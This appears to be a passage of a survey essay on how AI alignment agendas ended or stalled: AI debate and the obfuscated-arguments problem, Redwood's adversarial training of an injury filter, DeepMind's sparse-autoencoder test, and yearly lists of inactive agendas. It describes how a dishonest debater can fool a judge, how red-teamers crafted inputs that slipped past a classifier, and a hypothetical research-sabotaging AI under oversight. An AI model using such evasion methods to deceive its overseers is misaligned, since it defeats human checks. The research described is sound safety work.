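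Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to distrust this particular argument, since finding factors is obviously much harder than running the test. But they also gave a general method for constructing such arguments. Suppose Alice wants to convince the judge that a bridge will carry heavy lorries, when both debaters know from experience of similar bridges that it won't. She picks a related claim that is about as likely to be true as false, such as that the deck is stiff enough to spread the load. She then argues that the deck is stiff enough, and that if it is, the bridge will carry the lorries. One of these claims must be false, but neither debater knows which.

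Alice defends each claim in the same way, so two claims become four, then eight. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and in the strictly logical version of the recipe exactly one is false. If the judge checks one at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 1 in 1,024. Bob would need to check 973 claims to have a 95% chance of finding it. If a judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and then checks 100 claims without finding an error, the judge should put the chance that it is sound at only about 53%.

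The judge cannot simply reject long arguments, because an honest debater may need one too. A dishonest opponent can then claim that it contains a mistake he can't find. Whether or not a complicated argument is sound, the judge sees one debater who is confident in it and another who doubts it, and each step the judge checks is almost certain to be correct.

### The human experiments

Barnes and Christiano found this problem by having people debate physics questions. They wanted judges who could reason well but knew less physics than the debaters, so they accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

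At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive and ambiguous, so the researchers changed the rules to prevent this. For example, a debater could make a vague statement early on and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a copy saved when the statement was made. People cannot be copied, so the researchers had a teammate who had seen only the debate up to that point answer the questions instead.

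No change to the debate rules stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had studied. They published examples about melting icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The honest arguments were also long, and two of them contained about 30 claims each when less than half expanded. The judge often needed to be 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

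These results are suggestive but limited. The write-up gives examples but not the rate at which dishonest debaters won. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, one of the researchers replied that nobody had tested this systematically. Another reader wanted the questions and arguments released as a dataset, and others found that some of the linked documents were private. Still, anyone who knew some physics could try the method.

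Barnes and Christiano thought debate might still verify arguments too large for an unaided person to follow, provided the arguments were small enough to search, or so robust that only many errors could overturn them. But they believed many important decisions have no such argument behind them. They suggested looking for kinds of argument in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or for ways to trust what a model has learned from data without arguing for each answer. They thought theory or experiments with AI models would probably be better ways to study the second approach than experiments with people.

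They claimed only modest originality. Irving and others had raised the general worry years earlier, and the experiments added evidence that people could exploit the problem in ordinary language.

### From 2020 to doubly-efficient debate

The news spread quickly among alignment researchers, and within weeks the Alignment Newsletter listed it first among its highlights. Published work on debate was then sparse for a while, though some experiments continued and another group took up the idea. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the speaker called human-moderated debate between AIs the group's main agenda for making AI answers trustworthy, and credited Irving, Christiano, Amodei and Barnes, among others.

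The first major theoretical response, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), came three years after the obstacle was published. It describes debates that an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computing power, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the task.

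In this kind of debate, Alice must write out every step of her argument in a form that a person could check. Bob reads it all and points to a faulty step, and the judge looks only at that step. In the bridge example, Alice would have to write out all 1,024 claims in enough detail for Bob to check each one, so she could no longer win by making claims that neither of them could settle.

But a complete argument that people could check may be far too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explained in June 2024 that a model may reach its answer by a short route that relies on concepts people don't have. The original form of debate appealed because it let debaters skip most of the full argument, but the 2023 version gave up this advantage.

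### Making the arguer point to the error

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) later tried to restore the shortcut by changing what happens when neither debater can find a flaw. In their protocol, Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of having to say which one is false. Alice must then choose a claim and say whether Bob's number is too high or too low. The debate moves to that claim, and human judgement settles the last round.

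Suppose Alice presents her bridge argument as four claims, each resting on four more, until the fifth layer has 1,024 claims. Bob gives each of the first four a one in four chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't reliably say which of his numbers is wrong. The claim she picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only a quarter. If she continues this way, his error shrinks to about 1/16 in the second layer and 1/1,024 in the fifth. Alice earns almost nothing, and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

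This creates a difficulty for honest provers, because Bob can also give low probabilities to claims that are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest prover can find a stable argument. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must satisfy

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρε,

where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose a drug counts as effective when most studies favour it, and two thirds do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, and a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion. In an argument that needs all 1,024 steps to be true, ρ is 1,024. A doubt of 0.1% about each step is then enough to remove any guarantee about the conclusion.

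If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because an honest Bob can still defeat false arguments on average. Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of claims in each layer, so Alice can present only a few at a time.

Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of the obstacle. In an online discussion of the protocol, she said she had always seen the problem as how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can avoid deception by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that means ignoring good ones too. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original post, and she found the paper's title, which is the same in the July 2026 version, slightly misleading.

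She also cautioned that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used poor tactics, and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. If so, obfuscation could be rarer in practice than the 2020 results suggested, and anyone who abandoned debate because of those results would have done so too early.

### A stronger protocol and a proven limit

The first version of the 2025 paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found and corrected the error, and are now co-authors. *Debate is efficient with your time*, from February 2026, still lists only the three original authors when it cites the paper.

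Those three researchers then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, which makes her lose, or choose one of her claims to examine further. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her. If the true number is below half, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her by picking one of them at random. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support her, a single error could overturn the majority, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

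With three layers of such claims, each run catches Alice with probability at least 1 in 64. About 190 runs would therefore catch her 95% of the time, whereas checking the whole tree would require examining 970,299 claims. Honesty is also the best strategy under this protocol, on every question and against any opponent. The 2025 protocol's weaker guarantees held only on average.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. To get past this limit, researchers will have to assume more about how human judgement works. Li and colleagues call obfuscated arguments "a major obstacle" to earlier work, and their theorem makes precise part of the 2020 conclusion of Barnes and Christiano, who had thought that people could trust a long argument only if it was small or robust.

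### A safety case and mixed experiments

In May 2025, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which set out what else debate would need. They imagined an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their case is that debate training would make the system honest on all but a small share of questions, that continued training would keep it honest, and that the company could tolerate the remaining mistakes.

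One of the sketch's main assumptions is that there are no obfuscated arguments. It also assumes that people's judgements are good enough, and that the system does not avoid useful strategies during training to keep its existing behaviour. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case on this basis. They relied on prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscation, but that protocol's main theorem still contained the error.

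Experiments only partly support the first step, that debate helps judges. Buhl and colleagues report that debate helped when debaters could see information hidden from the judge, but not when everyone saw much the same material.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested that harder setting with programming problems and visual puzzles. One AI gave an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker AI judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher than when it heard only the first AI defend its answer. Debate had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it, but five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule.

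Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these tests. Most of the gain came from a single independent criticism, which fits poorly with a proposal built on long exchanges. Elasky and colleagues did not test whether rebuttals are useful during training, where the original proposal relies on them.

Human judges benefited more clearly from debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Across five experiments with 507 people, debates about scientific and technological discoveries raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the test behind that claim gave a p-value of 1.0, which is no evidence for it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had worried that judges would believe whatever they wanted to believe. The title of another 2026 paper, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive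 Biases*, suggests a similar concern.

None of these results shows that debate still works when a debater is trained to obfuscate. In the 2025 discussion with Barnes, a researcher planning new debate experiments said that studies since Barnes's own had been too weak to detect the problem. Most experimenters, then, had not properly tested for the obstacle, even though it had been public for more than four years.

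### Did publishing the obstacle cause the progress?

Later researchers knew about the 2020 post. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Barnes in the introduction to the 2025 paper and take their main example of obfuscation from her. The safety case and the experimental paper *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also cite the post. The 2023 theory paper cites related work by Barnes and Christiano and addresses a more general form of the same worry, that a dishonest debater may have an advantage when computing power is limited.

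Citations show that researchers knew of the post, but not that it changed their work. The main reason to doubt that it did is that Irving would have known about the obstacle even if Barnes and Christiano had published nothing. He had raised the general problem before 2020 and commented on drafts of the post. He also helped write the original proposal, the papers that introduced the 2023 and 2025 protocols, and the safety case.

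Other changes also helped. In 2018 language models were too weak to debate in ordinary language, whereas Elasky and colleagues could use some of the strongest models of early 2026 in their experiments. The theorems needed no model, but the 2025 proof used a mathematical idea that other researchers had published only in 2021. Debate had also gained support from institutions, including Google DeepMind and the UK institute, and the Australian government funded *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

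Publication made the clearest difference after the theorem appeared. Researchers outside the original team could find its error because the proof was public, and their repair led to a better protocol. That is strong evidence for publishing an attempted solution in detail, but weaker evidence for publishing the obstacle, since Irving might well have worked on the same theorem anyway. The 2020 experiments may have made the problem seem more urgent to him by showing that it arises in ordinary arguments, but that is a guess.

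### The comparison with amplification

There are fewer signs that the field learned from amplification. Outsiders checked and corrected the work on debate, but they had no clean write-up of the arguments against amplification to check, as Christiano conceded in 2021. Several people worked on debate's obstacle under its own name, while Christiano did most of the work on amplification's obstacles himself, under new names. Newcomers could also see that debate was active, since Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists five pieces of work with "debate" in their titles. A newcomer to amplification had to ask its inventor whether anyone was still pursuing it.

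But the 2020 post described the obstacle as a possible limit on both debate and amplification. Barnes explained in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast that the two methods correspond closely. Where amplification passes small tasks to copies of a model, debate has two models propose answers and criticise them. If announcing the obstacle had been enough to prompt follow-up work, amplification should have attracted a similar series of responses.

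The obstacle was explained in less detail for amplification than for debate. When a reader asked how the problem affected amplification, one of the researchers gave a short answer and promised a full post. The researcher said the problem arises when a question is split into parts that the model can't answer, because nobody can tell a bad split from a good one without working through the whole tree of subquestions. A later reader could not find the promised post and asked whether the obstacle was the main reason for declining interest in amplification.

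The fuller account may have helped debate, but Irving kept working on debate, while Christiano turned much of his attention away from amplification. Debate is also a game with fixed rules, so theorists could prove things about it without waiting for better models. With only two agendas and these other differences between them, we cannot tell how much the fuller account contributed.

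## Failures published with their experiments: Redwood and Google DeepMind

Redwood Research and a team at Google DeepMind both published their disappointing experiments, so outsiders could examine far more of their work than of MIRI's. Neither group claimed to have reached a dead end. Redwood, a nonprofit in Berkeley, reported in 2022 on an attempt to make a language model extremely reliable. In 2025 the DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting what happens inside AI models, had failed a practical test.

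### Redwood's injury filter

Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails badly and then training the model on them. Redwood hoped the method could prevent failures so serious that even one would be too many, such as an AI system hacking the data centre it runs in. In August 2021 its researchers began practising on a harmless substitute, in which a language model had to continue pieces of fan fiction without ever writing a sentence in which someone got hurt.

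The rule about injuries was arbitrary. Redwood wanted a task where ordinary people could recognise a failure but nobody could define one with a formula, because it expected real catastrophes to be like that.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a generator read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A classifier then estimated the chance that the new sentence added an injury, and the system kept drawing proposals until one scored below a strict threshold. The researchers wanted a filter so good that nobody could find a story opening with a noticeable chance of producing an injury, but they did not set a target failure rate.

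They trained the classifier on about 166,000 snippets that contractors had labelled, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it on the failures they found. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier passed as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors edited violent snippets with a tool that showed which words most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

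On ordinary stories, nearly all of the reduction in injuries came from the strict threshold. The generator alone wrote an injury about 2.4% of the time. Filtering cut this to about 0.003% before any adversarial training, and human raters liked the filtered sentences almost as much as the unfiltered ones. Adversarial training then made no measurable difference. In the final version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues report that the first and last classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in the test set. These counts are too small to compare the classifiers precisely, since a classifier that misses two injuries in one test could easily miss none or four in the next.

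Adversarial training did help against deliberate attacks. The average time contractors needed to fool a classifier rose from 13 minutes for the first to 26 for the last when they used the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes when they didn't. The failures they found in the last classifier also tended to be less blatant.

Redwood first announced this in May 2022 as progress towards techniques that might make deceptive AI much less likely. One reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and asked whether the method had really worked, since a doubling was probably the easiest gain. A member of the team replied that he had hoped for more too. He still thought the classifier was quite robust, and guessed that someone without the tool would need at least several hours to find a clear failure.

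Readers also questioned the claims about the tool. Redwood had calculated that finding a failure with it took about a thousandth as much effort as finding one by random sampling. But people who attack a classifier without the tool don't sample at random either. When the team compared people with and without the tool, those who had it were 1.5 to 2 times as fast. The first version of the paper had reported a tenfold speedup, based on an informal experiment.

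### Redwood's second account

Four months later Redwood published a less favourable account by the paper's first author, Daniel Ziegler, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). He wrote that "the tone of our original blog post was too positive" and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. Redwood added a note to the original post to warn new readers.

Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass the filter. The team found that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it passed more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples as safe, although people had labelled most such examples as describing injuries.

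Redwood Research listed three things it would have done differently:

- It would have trained on worse failures. Redwood had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. In a typical one, a character merely hints that her companion cut someone's throat the day before. A classifier trained on hints had little reason to improve on exploding eyes.
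- It would have retrained the classifier far more often. The team did so only once while collecting examples with the tool, and many contractors found a trick that worked and used it repeatedly. The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of these attacks instead of becoming better at spotting injuries. Frequent retraining would have forced contractors to find new tricks.
- It would have chosen a different task. The classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand a sentence, and a larger model would have made fewer such mistakes without teaching anyone much about alignment. Redwood was more worried about catastrophes that take skill to cause. It could have counted only vivid descriptions of injuries and trained the generator itself to avoid them. A model too weak to describe an injury would then almost never fail, and a model able to describe one should also be able to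 learn not to.

Redwood did not think its results showed that adversarial training fails, because the team's poor choices could explain them. MIRI had said something similar about its private programme, but Redwood's readers could judge the explanation against published details. The classifier had only about 300 million parameters and had trained on about 4,900 tool-assisted examples, and contractors had used the tool to attack only two versions of it.

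These details help with the calculation that was hard to make for MIRI. Suppose a reader gives adversarial training a 20% chance of being able to produce extreme reliability, and thinks a first attempt on this scale had only a 5% chance of showing it even if the method can do so. After the failure, the reader's 20% should fall to about 19%. These numbers are invented, but a reader could defend giving the attempt a low chance by citing what Redwood disclosed.

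One reader tested the exploding-eyes example on GPT-3, which missed the injury when asked directly but found it when prompted to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because he had built the example to fool a different model, and that the useful test was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking GPT-3 with the same tools. This quick exchange was possible only because Redwood had printed the example in full.

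Another reader asked why the project was over if the team knew how to improve it. Ziegler replied that the changes would mean starting almost from scratch, and the team expected to learn faster from simpler tasks that a computer could check. Redwood still called adversarial training one of the most promising ways to prevent catastrophic failures.

In March 2023 critics of Redwood wrote that, as far as they understood, it had largely dropped adversarial training. The team still planned to continue when Ziegler wrote the September post, so the post can't include the reasons for that decision. Although it was a thorough account of one failed project, a newcomer could have taken it as evidence that Redwood was still pursuing the wider agenda.

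Admitting the mistake seems to have done Redwood's reputation little harm. One reader later praised the team for correcting itself in the post and thought the team had not overstated its results in the same way since. Later writers linked to the post, including in an introductory chapter on adversarial training and in two posts on why robustness matters for safety. These links show that people found the account, but not that it changed what they worked on.

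### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word in the text. A single number seldom corresponds to a single concept. A common hypothesis is that the model represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across the whole list. The list can then hold far more concepts than it has numbers, provided only a few are active at once.

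A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find these directions. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, x is the list of activations. The SAE first calculates how strongly each of its features is present,

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc),

where f sets most of the strengths to zero. It then rebuilds the activations from the few features that remain:

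x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction for one feature. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss as small as possible, on average over many activations:

L = E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁].

The first term is the squared error in the rebuilt activations. The second is λ times the sum of the feature strengths, and it penalises explanations that use many features. Some newer SAEs limit the number of active features directly.

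Suppose an SAE rebuilds the activations for the last word of "Golden Gate Bridge" from features for bridges, San Francisco and landmarks, with strengths of 3, 2 and 1. If the squared error is 2 and λ is 0.5, the loss is 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. Adding a feature for red paint with a strength of 1 would reduce the error to 1.8 but raise the loss to 1.8 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.3, so training would favour leaving that feature out.

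Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts an SAE should find. They read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it represents. If the features matched the model's own concepts, researchers might be able to list everything the model was representing, including signs of deception that nobody had thought to look for.

A linear probe is simpler. Researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and train a formula to tell them apart:

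P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Training the probe finds one weight for each activation, collected in w, and a constant b. Like an SAE feature, the probe uses one direction in the activations, but people have to choose the property it detects and label the examples. A probe for harmful requests will not reveal an unexpected problem of another kind.

Two teams, one of them at Anthropic, introduced SAEs for language models in 2023. The method soon became very popular, according to *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, an essay by an interpretability researcher. Anthropic briefly released a version of its Claude model with a Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, and the model talked about the bridge constantly. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind made it a main goal to build SAEs for larger models and study how SAEs work. It also publicly released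 a large set of SAEs called Gemma Scope.

### DeepMind's test

It was hard to tell whether SAEs found the right concepts, because nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to compare theirs with. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore looked for a practical task to test SAEs on. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already be able to do something that simpler methods could not.

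They chose to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model, including kinds of request absent from the detector's training data. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because a linear probe, which can use every activation, might pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A detector limited to a few meaningful features should be more likely to rely on danger or violence, which would still be present in unfamiliar requests.

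The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. The team also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

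The linear probe detected harmful prompts almost perfectly. The team measured the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The probe reached 1.0 on the training prompts and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

A detector that used the single best SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. Detectors with about 20 features fitted them well and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

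The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations instead of the original activations. This lowered the probe's score by less than 0.003 on familiar test prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it lowered the score by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with SAEs given extra chat training. The SAEs were evidently discarding some information about harmful intent.

SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the best features for separating the two groups of prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this false clue and others like it. The cleaning also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same clues, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The team thought it could probably have found the clues by simpler methods, given more time.

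Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAEs had failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The SAEs might instead have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training could fix. Their features might also have represented false clues as clearly as real ones.

### What the team announced

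Smith and colleagues published the results in March 2025 and announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They doubted that SAEs would transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, but they did not think SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. They described what might lead them to return to the work, such as real progress on the method's known faults, and suggested what other researchers could study in the meantime.

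The team deprioritised SAE work and gave the kind of reasons that an explicit retraction requires. A reader could rerun the test because the model and the original SAEs were public, although part of the test data was internal to Google. A reader could also accept every result and still work on SAEs, since the team had explained which faults it thought might be fixable.

Smith and colleagues found the result of the harmful-intent test disheartening but wrote that it would not have changed their direction by itself. Other researchers had also reported disappointing results when they used SAEs to build probes on many other datasets, make models forget dangerous knowledge, and steer what models wrote. Anthropic, however, had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse, and SAEs had shown some promise in auditing models for hidden aims. Still, the DeepMind team thought that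 if SAEs were a great step forward, good uses should have been easier to find.

### Sam Marks's objection

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the test did not address the main claims people had made for SAEs: that they represent concepts crisply and can break activations down into a complete set of them. In his view, the team had tested the idea that detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought that idea could be false, in which case even a perfect SAE might not help a detector handle unfamiliar prompts.

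Marks thought a fair test would let people use what they understood about the features. His example was a system that guesses people's professions from short biographies. If nearly all the nurses in its training data are women and nearly all the professors are men, it may learn to guess from gender. A researcher can read the features, switch off those about gender, and improve the system without new labelled examples. A plain linear probe offers no obvious way to do this.

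But Marks acknowledged that someone else had shown that simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. He concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, and was less confident that his method would work on harder ones. He still thought the argument for using interpretability on such problems was sound.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that he had changed his mind for several reasons, not just because of one test. Several practical uses had failed, researchers kept finding faults in SAEs, and the few successes looked narrow or contrived. He admitted it was awkward to announce an overall judgement alongside an experiment that was only one reason for it. He also thought detecting harmful intent mattered in its own right. He would have accepted an SAE that came close to the probe, but a large gap suggested the SAE had not found the right concepts.

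Marks seems right about the detectors with few features. Smith and colleagues had already conceded that they were no longer sure even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task. But his objection does not apply to the probe on rebuilt activations. That probe could use everything the SAE preserved, so its lower score shows that the SAE itself lost useful information. Marks agreed in the same discussion that poor rebuilding counted against SAEs in particular.

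By the end, they disagreed mainly about what SAEs were for. One participant compared SAEs to methods that sort data into clusters, which can suggest ideas without revealing the model's true concepts. Marks said he had always treated SAEs that way. He accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed.

### Interpretability after the announcement

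By late 2025 the Google DeepMind team had moved away from SAEs and had also given up the ambition of fully reverse-engineering models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it chose instead to solve specific safety problems and measure progress on test tasks. The team advised researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and to design new ones only when those failed. This advice generalised the lesson of the harmful-intent test, in which the simple method had performed better.

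In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported the change by citing Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested. In that work, too, a simple way of adjusting activations had worked better than complex methods. The podcast host Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

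Other researchers took up the label. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists it as an agenda with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time workers, and includes Marks's work on auditing models for hidden aims among its outputs. Marks had defended SAEs, and the new agenda did not forbid using them. The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers must choose between understanding the model and improving a score.

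Anthropic kept using methods closely related to SAEs. Its researchers linked features into circuits to trace how a Claude model reached its answers, and they added an extra term for whatever the features failed to explain. If that term strongly affected an answer, they knew the features had missed something. Researchers elsewhere continued to propose and test new kinds of SAE.

The "Sanity Checks" paper, from February 2026, tested whether SAEs find the true features in data where those features are known. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time. They trained four leading kinds of SAE on this data and specified how many features each should find.

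The paper became known for finding that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. The revised version gives separate results for four kinds of SAE. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three kinds recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, so a researcher who had heard only the 9% figure might have given up on all four. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which shows that an SAE can rebuild activations well without finding the right features. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

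Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models and compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones. In one version, each feature's direction began at random and could turn by at most about 37 degrees during training. These SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones on the standard tests:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Handicapped SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Features that people can interpret | 0.90 | 0.87 |
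| Probing with single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts in the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

However, training can still change a direction a lot within a turn of 37 degrees. Training the directions clearly helped, because when the researchers fixed the random directions completely, the score for rebuilding activations fell to 0.58 and the score for editing facts to about 0.6.

Probing was the exception. At one setting, an SAE with completely fixed directions matched an ordinary one, both scoring 0.70. An SAE has tens of thousands of features, so some will match almost any concept by chance. This partly supports Marks, because a test that barely separates trained directions from random ones is a poor way to judge whether an SAE has found a model's concepts. But Korznikov and colleagues did not run DeepMind's test on unfamiliar prompts, and they described their results as a criticism of how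 researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Why others changed course

The SAE essay describes the DeepMind announcement as the turning point. Researchers had been enthusiastic in 2023 and 2024, but after the announcement people told the essayist that SAEs didn't work and implied that he should study something else. He considered this an overcorrection, although SAEs had not helped his own research.

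His account also shows how the DeepMind team's message lost its qualifications as it spread. He heard that "SAEs don't work" and recalled that the team was stopping work on them and turning to probes. The team had said that it would keep SAEs among its tools, and that it would next study how models differ from one another and how deceptive models and reasoning models work. A prominent group's verdict could end sound work when people repeat it without its qualifications.

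Other researchers had their own reasons to abandon SAEs. A group led by Lee Sharkey gave up on them because of its theory of how models represent concepts, and began taking apart a model's weights instead of its activations. Another team had found that a standard way of interpreting SAE features seemed to work about as well on models with random weights as on trained ones. The essay describes both as part of an already growing discontent with SAEs.

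The parallel results were not entirely separate from the announcement either. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan both signed the DeepMind post and co-authored the main study of SAE probes that the post cited, so counting the two as the same conclusion from independent groups would overstate the evidence.

The accumulated results and the announcement probably both mattered, but to different people. The DeepMind team says the results persuaded it, and people who followed the research closely could read the same papers. The announcement probably had more effect on people who followed it less closely, because they learned from it what a leading team had concluded. Korznikov and colleagues cite the DeepMind post and another negative result as background to their paper, which is consistent with this but does not show that either one prompted the paper. The essay's author is only one observer, and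 he had not followed SAEs closely at their peak.

### A programme that failed for other reasons

Some public accounts of failure in alignment have little to do with research methods. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, is about the Moonshot Alignment Program, though it could be mistaken for an account of a failed research agenda. For the program, an organiser at a group called AI Plans invited people to spend up to five weeks on the hardest parts of alignment. There were 298 applicants, but only about 15 people took part.

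The organiser blamed fixable mistakes. He had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, then found that nobody else on his team could give it. A colleague's software for ranking applicants took days to repair and was slower than ranking them by hand. The reading guides needed far more mathematics than he expected. The programme started two weeks late, and most applicants never took part.

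He planned to offer feedback to only 50 people next time, start with simple reading lists, and announce the programme at least three months ahead. One commenter suggested he should have started on time and sent the feedback a month after the programme ended. Anyone running a similar course could use this advice, but the episode provides no evidence about any approach to alignment, because hardly anyone got as far as trying one.

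## Yearly counts of inactive agendas

The endings described so far are unusually well documented. MIRI, Redwood and the DeepMind team all wrote something when they stopped, and Christiano answered questions about amplification for years. To see how agendas usually end, we would need a list of every agenda and what became of it. The Shallow Review comes closest to this, and each edition since 2023 has come with a list of inactive agendas called the Graveyard.

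### How the compilers decide what is active

The 2023 edition, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, was an index of links. Gavin wrote that he had included any agenda he had heard of if at least one person had recently been working on it. He guessed that he was a couple of months behind.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* started from the previous year's list. Its compilers spent about an hour on each entry and also reviewed the 100 highest-ranked posts, by votes and novelty, on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers. They moved agendas with no public output that year to a separate list, and those they knew to be inactive to the Graveyard.

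In 2025 the compilers spent about two hours on each of some 70 agendas. Software collected more than 3,000 candidate links, which the compilers then sorted by hand. According to the Shallow Review, ten friends read the draft, and the compilers asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best and contacted people from most of the silent agendas.

All three editions rely on public information, so a private programme like MIRI's could be active for years and still appear inactive. The compilers warn that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence about either.

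The editions also differ in how thoroughly the compilers searched. The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The compilers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, 200 links would have grown to only 288 by 2025. Most of the increase therefore probably came from a more thorough search, which should also find signs of activity in agendas that had seemed inactive.

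### The 2023 Graveyard

The first Graveyard appeared in a companion post, *Appendices to the live agendas*, and has at least 17 entries. The table below adds a short explanation of each idea, and the last column gives the compilers' comments on what happened to it.

| Entry | The idea | What became of it, according to the compilers |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious value learning | Learn what people value well enough for a powerful AI to act on it | No successor; the entry has a question mark |
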